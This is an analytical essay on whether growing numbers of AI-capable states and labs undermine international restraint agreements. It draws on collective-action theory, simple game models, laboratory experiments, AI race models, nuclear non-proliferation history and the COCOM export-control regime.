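Adding parties can also make cooperation harder when the benefit to each party stays the same. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, first argues that a deal becomes harder to find. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to identify what they both wanted and agree on it. In 1914 many more governments were involved, and it was far harder even to establish whose interests mattered. Five governments form 10 pairs that might have to settle something between them, and 50 governments form 1,225.

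A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, is too weak at home to keep its promises, or cannot tell whether others are keeping theirs. Monitors have more places to watch as well.

Punishing violators may be the hardest part of cooperation among many parties. Two states can sustain a bargain if each threatens to stop cooperating when the other does. Oye gives the example of 20 prisoners who have agreed not to confess. If one confesses and others retaliate by confessing too, they also hurt the prisoners who kept silent. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), add that the parties must be able to identify the violator, aim their retaliation at it, and have enough reason to take on the burden of punishing it. With many parties, each may hope that another will do the punishing.

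If one of 20 states trained a forbidden AI model, the other 19 could respond by resuming their own training, but that would multiply the danger they had signed the agreement to avoid. Refusing to sell the violator any more chips would hurt only the violator. If members lost the control points in the chip supply, they would therefore lose their most targeted punishment, and the number of parties would also grow.

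### The smallest group that gains on its own

Olson's critics reply that the size of the whole group may matter less than the size of the smallest part of it that would gain by cooperating alone. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling describes ice hockey players who went without helmets, partly because many feared that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. If enough players wore helmets together, those who wore them might all be better off even if the rest still refused. Schelling called the smallest such number *k*. Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that Olson had confused the size of a group with whether some part of it can gain by acting alone. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, agrees that size alone does not determine which groups can provide for themselves, since politics, technology and culture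 matter too.

Suppose there are *n* equal actors, and each must give up *c* to restrain itself. Restraint by any one actor gives every actor, itself included, a benefit *b*. If *c* is larger than *b*, no actor gains by restraining itself alone. If *k* actors restrain themselves together, each of them gains *kb* − *c*, which is positive once *k* exceeds *c*/*b*. If *c* is 3.5 and *b* is 1, the smallest group that gains has four members.

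| Members | Gain to each member | What one member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | Nothing, and it is better off |
| 4 | 0.5 | Nothing, because the other three then give up |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four carry on |

A group of four holds together because each member knows that the others would stop contributing if it left. Adding a fifth member makes the group unstable, because any one member can leave and still enjoy what the remaining four provide. This is true whatever the size of the whole population, but four members are 80% of a population of five and only 8% of a population of 50. More actors therefore need not destroy a small agreement, but the agreement will deal with a smaller part of the problem.

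The economist Scott Barrett made this kind of analysis central to the study of environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He concluded that a treaty nobody can enforce from outside will attract many members only when they have little to gain from it. Likewise, in the model here, if the cost of restraint rises to 49.5, all 50 actors must take part, and each gains only 0.5.

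Real states are far from equal, which makes small groups more useful. Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a few large states can provide a collective good together even when no single dominant state will. Suppose restraint by either of two large states gives everyone 3 instead of 1, at the same cost of 3.5. Neither would act alone, but if both did, each would gain 2.5, even if the other 48 did nothing. The United States and China could be in this position as long as they do most of the dangerous development.

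The model assumes that outsiders carry on as before. If they buy the chips that members no longer want, hire the members' researchers or take their customers, restraint is worth less than *b* and a workable group needs more members. The spread of AI capability could have this effect on an agreement between two large states even if nothing else about the agreement changed.

### Patience, and threats that nobody would carry out

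States deal with each other repeatedly, so one that violates an agreement can lose the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose the same actors choose whether to cooperate in every period, everyone sees what everyone else did, and one violation makes all of them stop cooperating for good. Let *δ* (delta) be the weight an actor gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. An actor with a *δ* of 0.9 cares nearly as much about the next period as about the present one.

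If all *n* actors restrain themselves, each gets *nb* − *c* in every period, which is worth (*nb* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. A violator avoids *c* and still benefits from the others' restraint, so it gets (*n* − 1)*b* once and nothing afterwards. Restraint is worth at least as much as violation if *δ* is at least (*c* − *b*)/(*b*(*n* − 1)).

The required patience falls as *n* grows, because a violator in a larger group has more cooperation to lose. This assumes that *b* stays the same. If each actor's restraint instead produces a fixed total benefit of 5, shared equally among all the actors, the required patience rises with *n*.

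| Actors | Patience needed if each gets 1 | Patience needed if all share 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No amount is enough | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Even in the right-hand column, going from five actors to 50 makes little difference. A "period" is the time a violator has before the others notice and react. If actors value next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, five could keep the agreement if they caught violations within about four and a half years, and 50 could if they caught them within about three and a half. If more parties also made cheating harder to spot, the longer delay could easily matter more than the smaller share.

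The figures in the left-hand column are too optimistic, because the threat behind them is hard to believe. If one of 50 actors cheats, the other 49 still gain 45.5 each by continuing and would get nothing by stopping, so they would probably tolerate the cheat. Once actors expect this, a second has reason to leave, and then a third. If the members always preferred to continue with whoever remained, departures would end only at four members, where the first model began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contributors often cannot punish free riders by withdrawing without harming themselves.

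### When one violation is enough

In both models, each actor that restrains itself makes things a little better. A ban on a catastrophic AI model may work differently. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines how safe everybody is. Hirshleifer called this kind of shared protection a *weakest-link* good.

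Suppose one violation is enough to ruin an agreement, and each party independently has a 98% chance of complying. An agreement between two parties then has about a 96% chance of holding. The chance falls to 82% with ten parties and 36% with 50. For an agreement among 50 parties to be as likely to hold as one between two, each party would need a 99.92% chance of complying, which makes it one twenty-fifth as likely to violate the agreement.

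The parties in this calculation are all the actors able to build the forbidden model, whether or not they have signed the agreement. A state that cannot train such a model is certain to comply, so its signature adds no risk. Once it can afford the training, its probability of compliance drops below 1, and the agreement becomes less safe even if the state has been a loyal member. This is the clearest way that the spread of capability weakens an agreement.

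Free riding is less of a problem here than in the earlier models. A government that believes the AI model would kill its own people has no reason to build it while others hold back. The likely violators are those that doubt the danger, expect to control it, or fail to control their own companies. But they can discourage the rest from complying, because a party's restraint matters only if all the others comply. The chance of that is 98% with two parties but only 37% with 50, so a party in the larger group may well decide that its sacrifice is probably pointless.

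The calculation also treats violations as independent. If all the parties responded to the same events in the same way, 50 of them might be almost as reliable as one. States are unlikely to be so alike, but some violations would have common causes, such as a false report that a rival was cheating.

The weakest-link model fits a ban on building something that could cause a global catastrophe wherever it was built, and a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since one publisher is enough to defeat the ban. It fits a rule meant to slow a race less well, because every developer that slows down may leave more time for safety work. It also fits less well when each misuse does limited damage, or when a small third country cannot upset the military balance between two powers.

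The model also doesn't fit if members can stop a violation before it does harm. For example, inspectors might find a forbidden training run and cut the power before it finished. If they stopped nine violations in ten, the chance of a successful one would fall from 2% to 0.2% per party, and an agreement among 50 parties would survive with a probability of 0.90, about the same as an agreement among five parties without such enforcement.

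### What people do in experiments

Economists have used public-goods games to test how group size affects cooperation. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), Mark Isaac and James Walker put participants in groups of four or ten and gave each person tokens to keep or put into a group account. Each token in the account paid every member of the group either 0.30 or 0.75 of its value. A selfish player would therefore keep every token, although the group did best if everyone gave all of theirs.

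These numbers let the researchers separate the effect of group size from the effect of the rate, which usually change together. A token given to a group of four at a rate of 0.75 produces a total benefit of 3 tokens, and so does a token given to a group of ten at 0.30. Moving from the group of four to the group of ten shares the same total among more people, as in the right-hand column of the patience table, and contributions fell. When the rate stayed the same, Isaac and Walker found no sign that the larger group gave less.

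Isaac, Walker and Williams tested groups of 40 and 100 in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994). When each token contributed returned 0.30 tokens to every member, the large groups contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four or ten. When the return was 0.75, group size made no significant difference. Because cash payments would have been expensive, students in most of these sessions earned extra course credit instead. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that large groups cooperate poorly simply because they are large.

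Later work revived some of the pessimism about larger groups. Daniele Nosenzo, Simone Quercia and Martin Sefton compared groups of four and eight in *Cooperation in Small Groups* (2015). With a low return per head, the larger groups again gave more. With a high return, they gave less, and when the researchers added groups of two and three, pairs cooperated most. One possible explanation is that people who expect little cooperation give more when their gift would help more people, while in a group that already cooperates well, each extra member is another person who might undermine cooperation.

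Group size hurt coordination far more in a weakest-link game. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose numbers from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more if the lowest number in the group was high, but a player who chose above it earned less than by matching it. If all had chosen 7, all would have earned the maximum, and nobody could have gained by choosing a lower number. Yet the lowest choice sank to 1 in every large group and stayed there. When two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

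That is the closest laboratory evidence about a ban that one party can ruin, and it favours premise 5. But the players' situation was very different from treaty-making, because they could not talk, sign anything or inspect one another. A state would do all three before giving up a weapon or a data centre.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people in a simulated AI race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Adding competitors could therefore increase recklessness, since more of them could be behind at once, but the experiment did not test this, and competitors who are far behind might give up.

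Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the number of players, using AI language models in place of people. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the group, and the pattern depended on which model was playing. The models could often recite the rules yet fail to keep track of the state of the game or work out their expected winnings, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

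### Races without an agreement

Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how dangerous development becomes without any agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early one. In the model, each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

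Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* equal teams. A team with more rivals therefore has less reason to avoid the added risk. If capability varies over the same range as safety, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

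Extra teams can instead make a race safer when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and with more teams, the strongest is less likely to be weak. Suppose each team minds a rival's success half as much as a disaster. If capability has the same range as safety, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72%. If capability has six times the range, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Extra teams therefore help mainly where capability matters so much that the race was already fairly safe.

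In most newer models, having more developers makes a race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

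Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between AI companies, or labs, through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of every lab.

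| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the catastrophe probability starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Gan also assumes in the table that extra labs add danger only by making everyone go faster. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up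 to five labs.

A common rule brings the risk down to 6% however many labs there are, so it is worth more to five labs than to two. But with more labs, each is also more tempted to break the rule. In a two-lab race, a lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the danger, measured by summing the monthly risks over the takeoff, by about 5 percentage points. With four labs, the reduction has to be more than twice as large.

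Leading by example also works better with two labs than with more. If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down too or speed up to seize the opportunity. In Gan's model, a single rival always slows down. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With four, it must be worth more than eight times that amount. When one of three labs nearly stops, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

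In this model, the number of labs matters because labs keep their findings to themselves. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would make everyone's models more dangerous. Every lab would then choose the pace that a common rule would set, however many labs there were. In practice, labs publish late and only in part, and the model leaves out what foreign rivals would do with the findings.

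Even two competitors can race disastrously. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at its own rate. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not stable, and each firm may hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder when the firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a longer lead before its rival reacts. The firms' beliefs about the danger and their ability to observe each other may therefore matter more than the addition of a third competitor.

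Most of this literature barely addresses large numbers of parties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both model two players and leave the formal treatment of more to later work. It is also unclear what number to use in the models that allow more. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, but it describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Most of the 47 are probably not in the race being modeled.

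### Small cores and the design of treaties

Miles Kahler, in *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), argued that large international bodies have often worked because a few powerful members did the hard bargaining and the rest joined the resulting agreement. In the postwar trade talks, for instance, the largest trading countries settled the main tariff cuts and then extended them to other members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar structure, with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council.

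A small core makes bargaining easier, but Oye warns that leaving states out usually shrinks the gains and often harms those states, which gives them a reason to undermine the deal. A small core also fails completely for some purposes. Two countries can open their markets to each other whatever a third one does, but they cannot keep a critical technology from an enemy if a third country will sell it. An AI agreement that depended on refusing chips to outsiders would have the same weakness.

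Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal treat membership as one of several features of a treaty in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They expect governments with more partners to rely more on a central body, which can collect information once for everyone, and to each accept less control over decisions. Where cheating is the main worry, they expect governments to restrict membership. On this view, a large number of parties calls for a different kind of treaty, and leads to failure only if governments refuse to accept one.

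Another way to deal with large numbers of parties is to give members a benefit that outsiders don't receive. In the first model, an actor that leaves a large agreement saves the cost of 3.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, gaining 2.5 overall. If membership carried a private benefit worth more than 2.5, such as access to chips, nobody would want to leave. Each member needs the same benefit whether there are five actors or 50, though with 50 somebody has to provide ten times as much in total.

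Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* that international arrangements are easier to maintain than to create, so governments may keep one going under conditions in which they could never have set it up. If so, an agreement that two states reach now might survive after ten more states develop frontier AI, even though the twelve could not have negotiated it from scratch. This is a reason to start early, but it also means that newcomers are less of a threat to an agreement that already exists.

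### A narrower version of premise 5

Premise 5 is false as a claim about numbers in general. A larger group can need less patience to sustain cooperation, may contribute more in laboratory experiments, and can contain a small group that gains by acting without the rest. The premise can hold only for parties whose participation is necessary, and then only if monitoring and enforcement do not improve enough to offset the growing number of those parties.

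In that form, the premise is strong when applied to a ban on any model that could cause a catastrophe wherever someone built it. For a rule that only slows development, the premise holds only if newcomers also make restraint worth less to existing members, for example by taking the lead from them. A state that buys a few thousand chips and trains a model well behind the frontier does not meet this condition.

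The first few additions may also do the most harm. Pairs did best in both the public-good and the weakest-link experiments, and in Gan's model adding a third lab raises the risk by 22 percentage points, while adding a fourth raises it by only 6. If governments behave at all similarly, a third power able to build the most dangerous models would matter more than a thirtieth. No experiment or model cited here tests this on states, which can inspect, bribe and threaten one another in ways the student participants could not.

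## Why fewer states built nuclear weapons than could have

The weakest-link calculation assumed that any state able to build a forbidden AI model has some chance of building it. The eighty-year history of nuclear weapons is evidence of how large such a chance can be. Far more states became able to build a bomb than built one, which most experts did not expect.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a future US president might face as many as 25. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), he based the warning on a secret memorandum from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara expected eight new nuclear states within a decade and many more after that, because the cost of getting the weapons might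 fall by a factor of two to five. The first two premises about AI follow the same reasoning.

By 1975 there were six nuclear powers, or seven counting India, which had tested a device in 1974. Today there are nine. The table shows which countries three forecasts named as candidates to build nuclear weapons. It draws on Yusuf's survey in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and on the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies.

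| Forecast | Candidates | Those that built weapons |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, 1963 | Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | China, India, Israel |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Canada, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | Pakistan, South Africa |

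None of the three lists includes North Korea.

The 1963 estimate also gave the time each country would need to test a device once it decided to: one or two years for Canada, two or three for Israel and Sweden, four or five for India and West Germany, and five or six for Italy and Japan. Canada was the closest and never built a bomb. The agencies had written that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. Yusuf thinks most forecasters of the time went wrong by concentrating on technology and neglecting intent.

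Kennedy's warning was conditional, though. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said the number of nuclear powers would rise "unless we are successful". Within months he had a partial ban. Some of the forecasts may have failed because governments believed them and acted to prevent the spread.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 countries that gained the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them acquired arsenals. Such counts depend heavily on how "capacity" is defined. Some of the 31 were probably years away from a bomb, and Sagan (2010) criticises Greenpeace's claim that 35 to 40 countries could make one within months.

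Even so, about a third of the 31 countries able to build nuclear weapons did so. If ten states could each train a catastrophic AI model, and each was as likely to hold back as those countries were, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 2%. That figure is too pessimistic a guide to what a treaty can do, because most of the ten nuclear states were not bound by one when they built their weapons. Six had them before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs without signing it, and only North Korea built them after joining.

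### Why most of them held back

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. If scarce material stopped most states, nuclear history offers little reassurance about AI, because cheaper technology should remove that obstacle. Scarcity can't have been what stopped the richer countries, though. By 1963 uranium was already much easier to obtain, and states without weapons had more than a hundred reactors in operation or under construction. The intelligence agencies put the cost of a minimal programme at $140–180 million up to the first test, while France had already spent $2.5 billion on its larger one. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reviewed the research, and the Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* (2017) summarises their view that cutting off materials or foreign help makes a programme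 more expensive but may not make it much less likely.

Many of the states most able to build nuclear weapons were American allies. In 1960, US analysts thought that West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan would rather cooperate with the United States than build their own weapons, as long as the US promise to defend them stayed credible. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, describes the arrangement as transactional, with both superpowers protecting allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. On this account, a well-protected state doesn't need a bomb, so the price of building one hardly matters.

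It would be harder to offer a substitute for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments want AI for their hospitals and exporters as well as their armies, and a foreign army can't help hospitals or exporters. An ally might settle for guaranteed access to American models, but the US government cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable almost overnight in June 2026. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit much of the success of American nonproliferation policy to a domestic consensus that made the country's promises believable for decades. American policy on chip exports, by contrast, has changed direction several times since the start of 2025.

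### Two rivals against the newcomers

Coe and Vaynman (2015) attribute this restraint to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had learned that a nuclear-armed ally is harder to lead. But a superpower that restrained its own friends while its rival armed others would have carried the burden of enforcement alone and given its rival an advantage. By acting together, they could share that burden and avoid being exploited. They had the means to coerce only a few states, so most others had to comply voluntarily as part of a wider bargain. Coe and Vaynman support this with the negotiating record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke its rules.

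The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the theory neglects the wider Cold War, including Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). His objection concerns why the superpowers cooperated, so their cooperation may still have worked even if he is right.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, a falling price is dangerous because it makes enforcement harder. Two powers might manage to coerce three reluctant states but not thirty. The theory also suggests that the United States and China could handle a fair number of newcomers if they agreed to, but they have not agreed to do so for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't start out as partners either. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), they spent part of the 1950s sharing nuclear technology with their allies, and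 soon afterwards worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The United States and China could similarly move from promoting open-weight models to restricting them, though inspectors could not monitor the models already released.

### The treaty, the taboo and the use of force

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The recognised nuclear powers, those that tested a device before 1967, promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to spread the weapons. It is hard to say how much restraint the treaty caused, because the states that least wanted a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Robichaud calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". A signal can still help two neighbours who would each build a bomb only if the other did. In 1963 the intelligence agencies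 expected an agreement to inhibit even some states that stayed outside it, although they were almost certain China would refuse to sign.

The reasons states did not build nuclear weapons do not depend on price, as long as inspectors can tell which states are keeping their promise not to build them. Cheaper training undermines AI agreements by making violations harder to detect.

The disarmament promise mattered less than one might think. In the 1960s, the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that other states were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers kept racing. They did, and had 57,000 weapons between them at the end of the Cold War, yet most states still abstained. Leading AI powers might likewise persuade others to hold back without giving up their own models, though the nuclear powers offered protection in return for abstaining.

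Robichaud suspects that a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons did more to limit proliferation than guarantees, controls or threats. The norm grew out of horror at the bombing of Hiroshima, and could in principle survive however cheap the weapons became. But domestic reluctance can give way. In 1963 the intelligence agencies saw strong psychological and political barriers to an Indian bomb, and India tested one eleven years later. AI has caused no comparable horror, and people who use it at work every day are unlikely to come to see it the way they see nuclear weapons.

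Some governments had their programmes stopped by force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) treats those strikes as a sign of how much even a crude first bomb matters. Bas and Coe model a government that watches a rival's programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. In their model, the government sometimes attacks by mistake or acts too late to stop the bomb. Smaller and faster programmes would give it less warning, so it would have to strike on weaker evidence or accept being surprised more often.

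These explanations are compatible. Scarce material probably mattered mainly because it slowed weapons programs, which gave other governments time to offer protection, threaten sanctions or negotiate. Jo and Gartzke date France's decision to build a bomb to December 1954 and a Chinese leadership meeting on the subject to January 1956. France tested its first device just over five years after that decision, and China tested its first nearly nine years after the meeting. Cheaper AI could shorten this kind of delay and so weaken restraint, even if cost was never the reason most states held back from the bomb.

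### The states that went ahead

Israel secretly built a nuclear bomb in 1967. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that when the United States failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building nuclear weapons, it pressed them to hide the weapons and not test them. Israel has never openly declared its arsenal. Egypt had threatened to develop nuclear explosives too, but dropped the idea after its defeat in the 1967 war. It seems an agreement can survive a country outside it having nuclear weapons, if that country keeps quiet about them.

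India openly tested a nuclear device in 1974, having used supposedly peaceful facilities to prepare it. In response, exporting countries coordinated their controls and dozens more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This did not stop Pakistan from following India. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Enforcement can therefore lapse if it depends on one great power and that power needs the violator's help.

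North Korea is the most worrying case for treaty design, because it secretly extracted plutonium while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. United Nations sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. But Japan and South Korea, both richer and at least as capable, have so far not built their own.

Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that leaving a few states out can be the superpowers' best choice, given how much it would take to threaten or bribe everyone. The world has coped with nine nuclear powers partly because a bomb does damage only when a government uses it, and fear of retaliation discourages that. An AI agreement meant only to slow a race could probably also succeed with a few outsiders.

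An agreement against AI that might escape human control could not work if some states stayed outside it, because the threat of retaliation does not deter accidents. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would also fail, because an outsider could release them to everyone. By contrast, the states that built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly kept the technology to themselves, apart from a black market run by a Pakistani scientist.

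### Does the comparison help?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) makes the most concrete case for learning from nuclear history. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Frontier training is also so expensive and physically hard to hide that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also compares chips to uranium, but it proposes keeping chips mainly from terrorists and small pariah states, and relying on the threat of sabotage between great powers.

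Horowitz and Kahn reply that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They see no such input for AI, citing chip smuggling, Chinese competition and better algorithms. They add that AI is useful across the whole economy and that, unlike the bomb, which a state either has or lacks, its military value rises by degrees.

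Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things at different times. Belfield's figures describe who can train frontier models in the 2020s. Horowitz and Kahn have the better argument about copies, and perhaps about the 2030s, but they overstate how hard nuclear material was to get. Thirty-one countries were able to build a bomb, so something besides scarcity must have held most of them back, and the lack of an AI equivalent of uranium matters less than they suggest. The larger problem is that guarantees and bargains may not have an AI equivalent either.

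The NPT offered countries help with nuclear power in exchange for not building nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain that this offer was workable because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. There is no similar distinction between a model that designs medicines and one that designs nerve agents. The nuclear distinction was not obvious at first, either. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) quotes a 1946 American report that found that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic power required the same industry. Engineers and negotiators may yet find a way to share AI's benefits without its most dangerous abilities, perhaps by selling access to a model while keeping its weights secret.

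Klyman and Piliero also count 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. A nuclear weapons programme begins with a government's decision, so an ally or rival knows whom to persuade. But an AI company can reach a forbidden capability while trying to build a better product, and its government may find out afterwards.

Governments may have less time to respond to the spread of AI than they had with nuclear weapons. Robichaud is encouraged by the three decades in which governments strengthened a weak nuclear regime. McNamara worried that the cost of nuclear weapons would fall by two to five times, and by Ho's best guess, a fivefold fall in the cost of AI training takes about eight months. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes using the interval before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it, instead of trying to prevent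 the spread. Such preparation would make an old AI model less dangerous over time if defenders patched the software flaws it could exploit. For a model that could help design a pathogen, the reduction in danger would depend on how quickly vaccines and other defences improved.

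## Export-control clubs and the arrival of new suppliers

Horowitz and Kahn argued that an export cartel works only while its members control something nobody else can supply. Exporting governments have run four large clubs of this kind since 1949, covering Western technology, nuclear equipment, missiles and conventional arms. Their history only partly supports the argument, because members damaged the clubs at least as much as outside competitors did.

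### How a supplier club works

The members of a supplier regime agree on a list of goods that could help a dangerous buyer. A company that wants to export a listed machine applies to its own government for a license, which the government grants or refuses under its own law. All members must agree to change the list or admit a new member. None of the four regimes rests on a treaty or has a set penalty for members that ignore its rules. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls the oldest of them a "gentlemen's agreement".

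An export-control club can weaken when a country outside it learns to make a listed item. If the members keep that country out, they lose sales by refusing to export the item, and the buyer gets it from the new supplier anyway. If they admit the country, it gains a veto, which makes agreement harder. For example, if each member independently had a 98% chance of accepting an addition to the list, seven members would all accept it 87% of the time, but 42 members would do so only 43% of the time.

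### COCOM, from 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM began with seven member governments. It eventually had 17 members, made up of the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (Lipson, 1999, *The Reincarnation of CoCom*).

COCOM had the strictest rules of the four clubs. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc first had to get the other members' unanimous approval. Governments could legally ignore the decision, but the United States discouraged this with a 1951 law denying American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the embargoed communist states.

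In the best-known breach, companies in two member states, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik of Norway, began selling the Soviet Union milling machines and their computer controllers in 1981. To get the equipment past their governments, Toshiba Machine disguised giant machines for cutting propellers as drilling machines, and Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its controllers were for simpler equipment, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The equipment was running in Leningrad by late 1984. Pentagon officials believed that the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*.

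COCOM relied on each member to police its own companies, and the sale went through because two members failed to do so. It did not require a new supplier or a disagreement among governments. The Soviet Union already had the machines when Japan tightened its enforcement after the scandal.

COCOM also faced competition from suppliers outside it. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that advanced computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools had become widely available from other countries, so refusing a licence only cost American producers the sale. The United States tried to get neutral European suppliers to cooperate with COCOM without making them members, and the National Academies judged this diplomacy moderately successful. By the time COCOM closed, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were cooperating with it.

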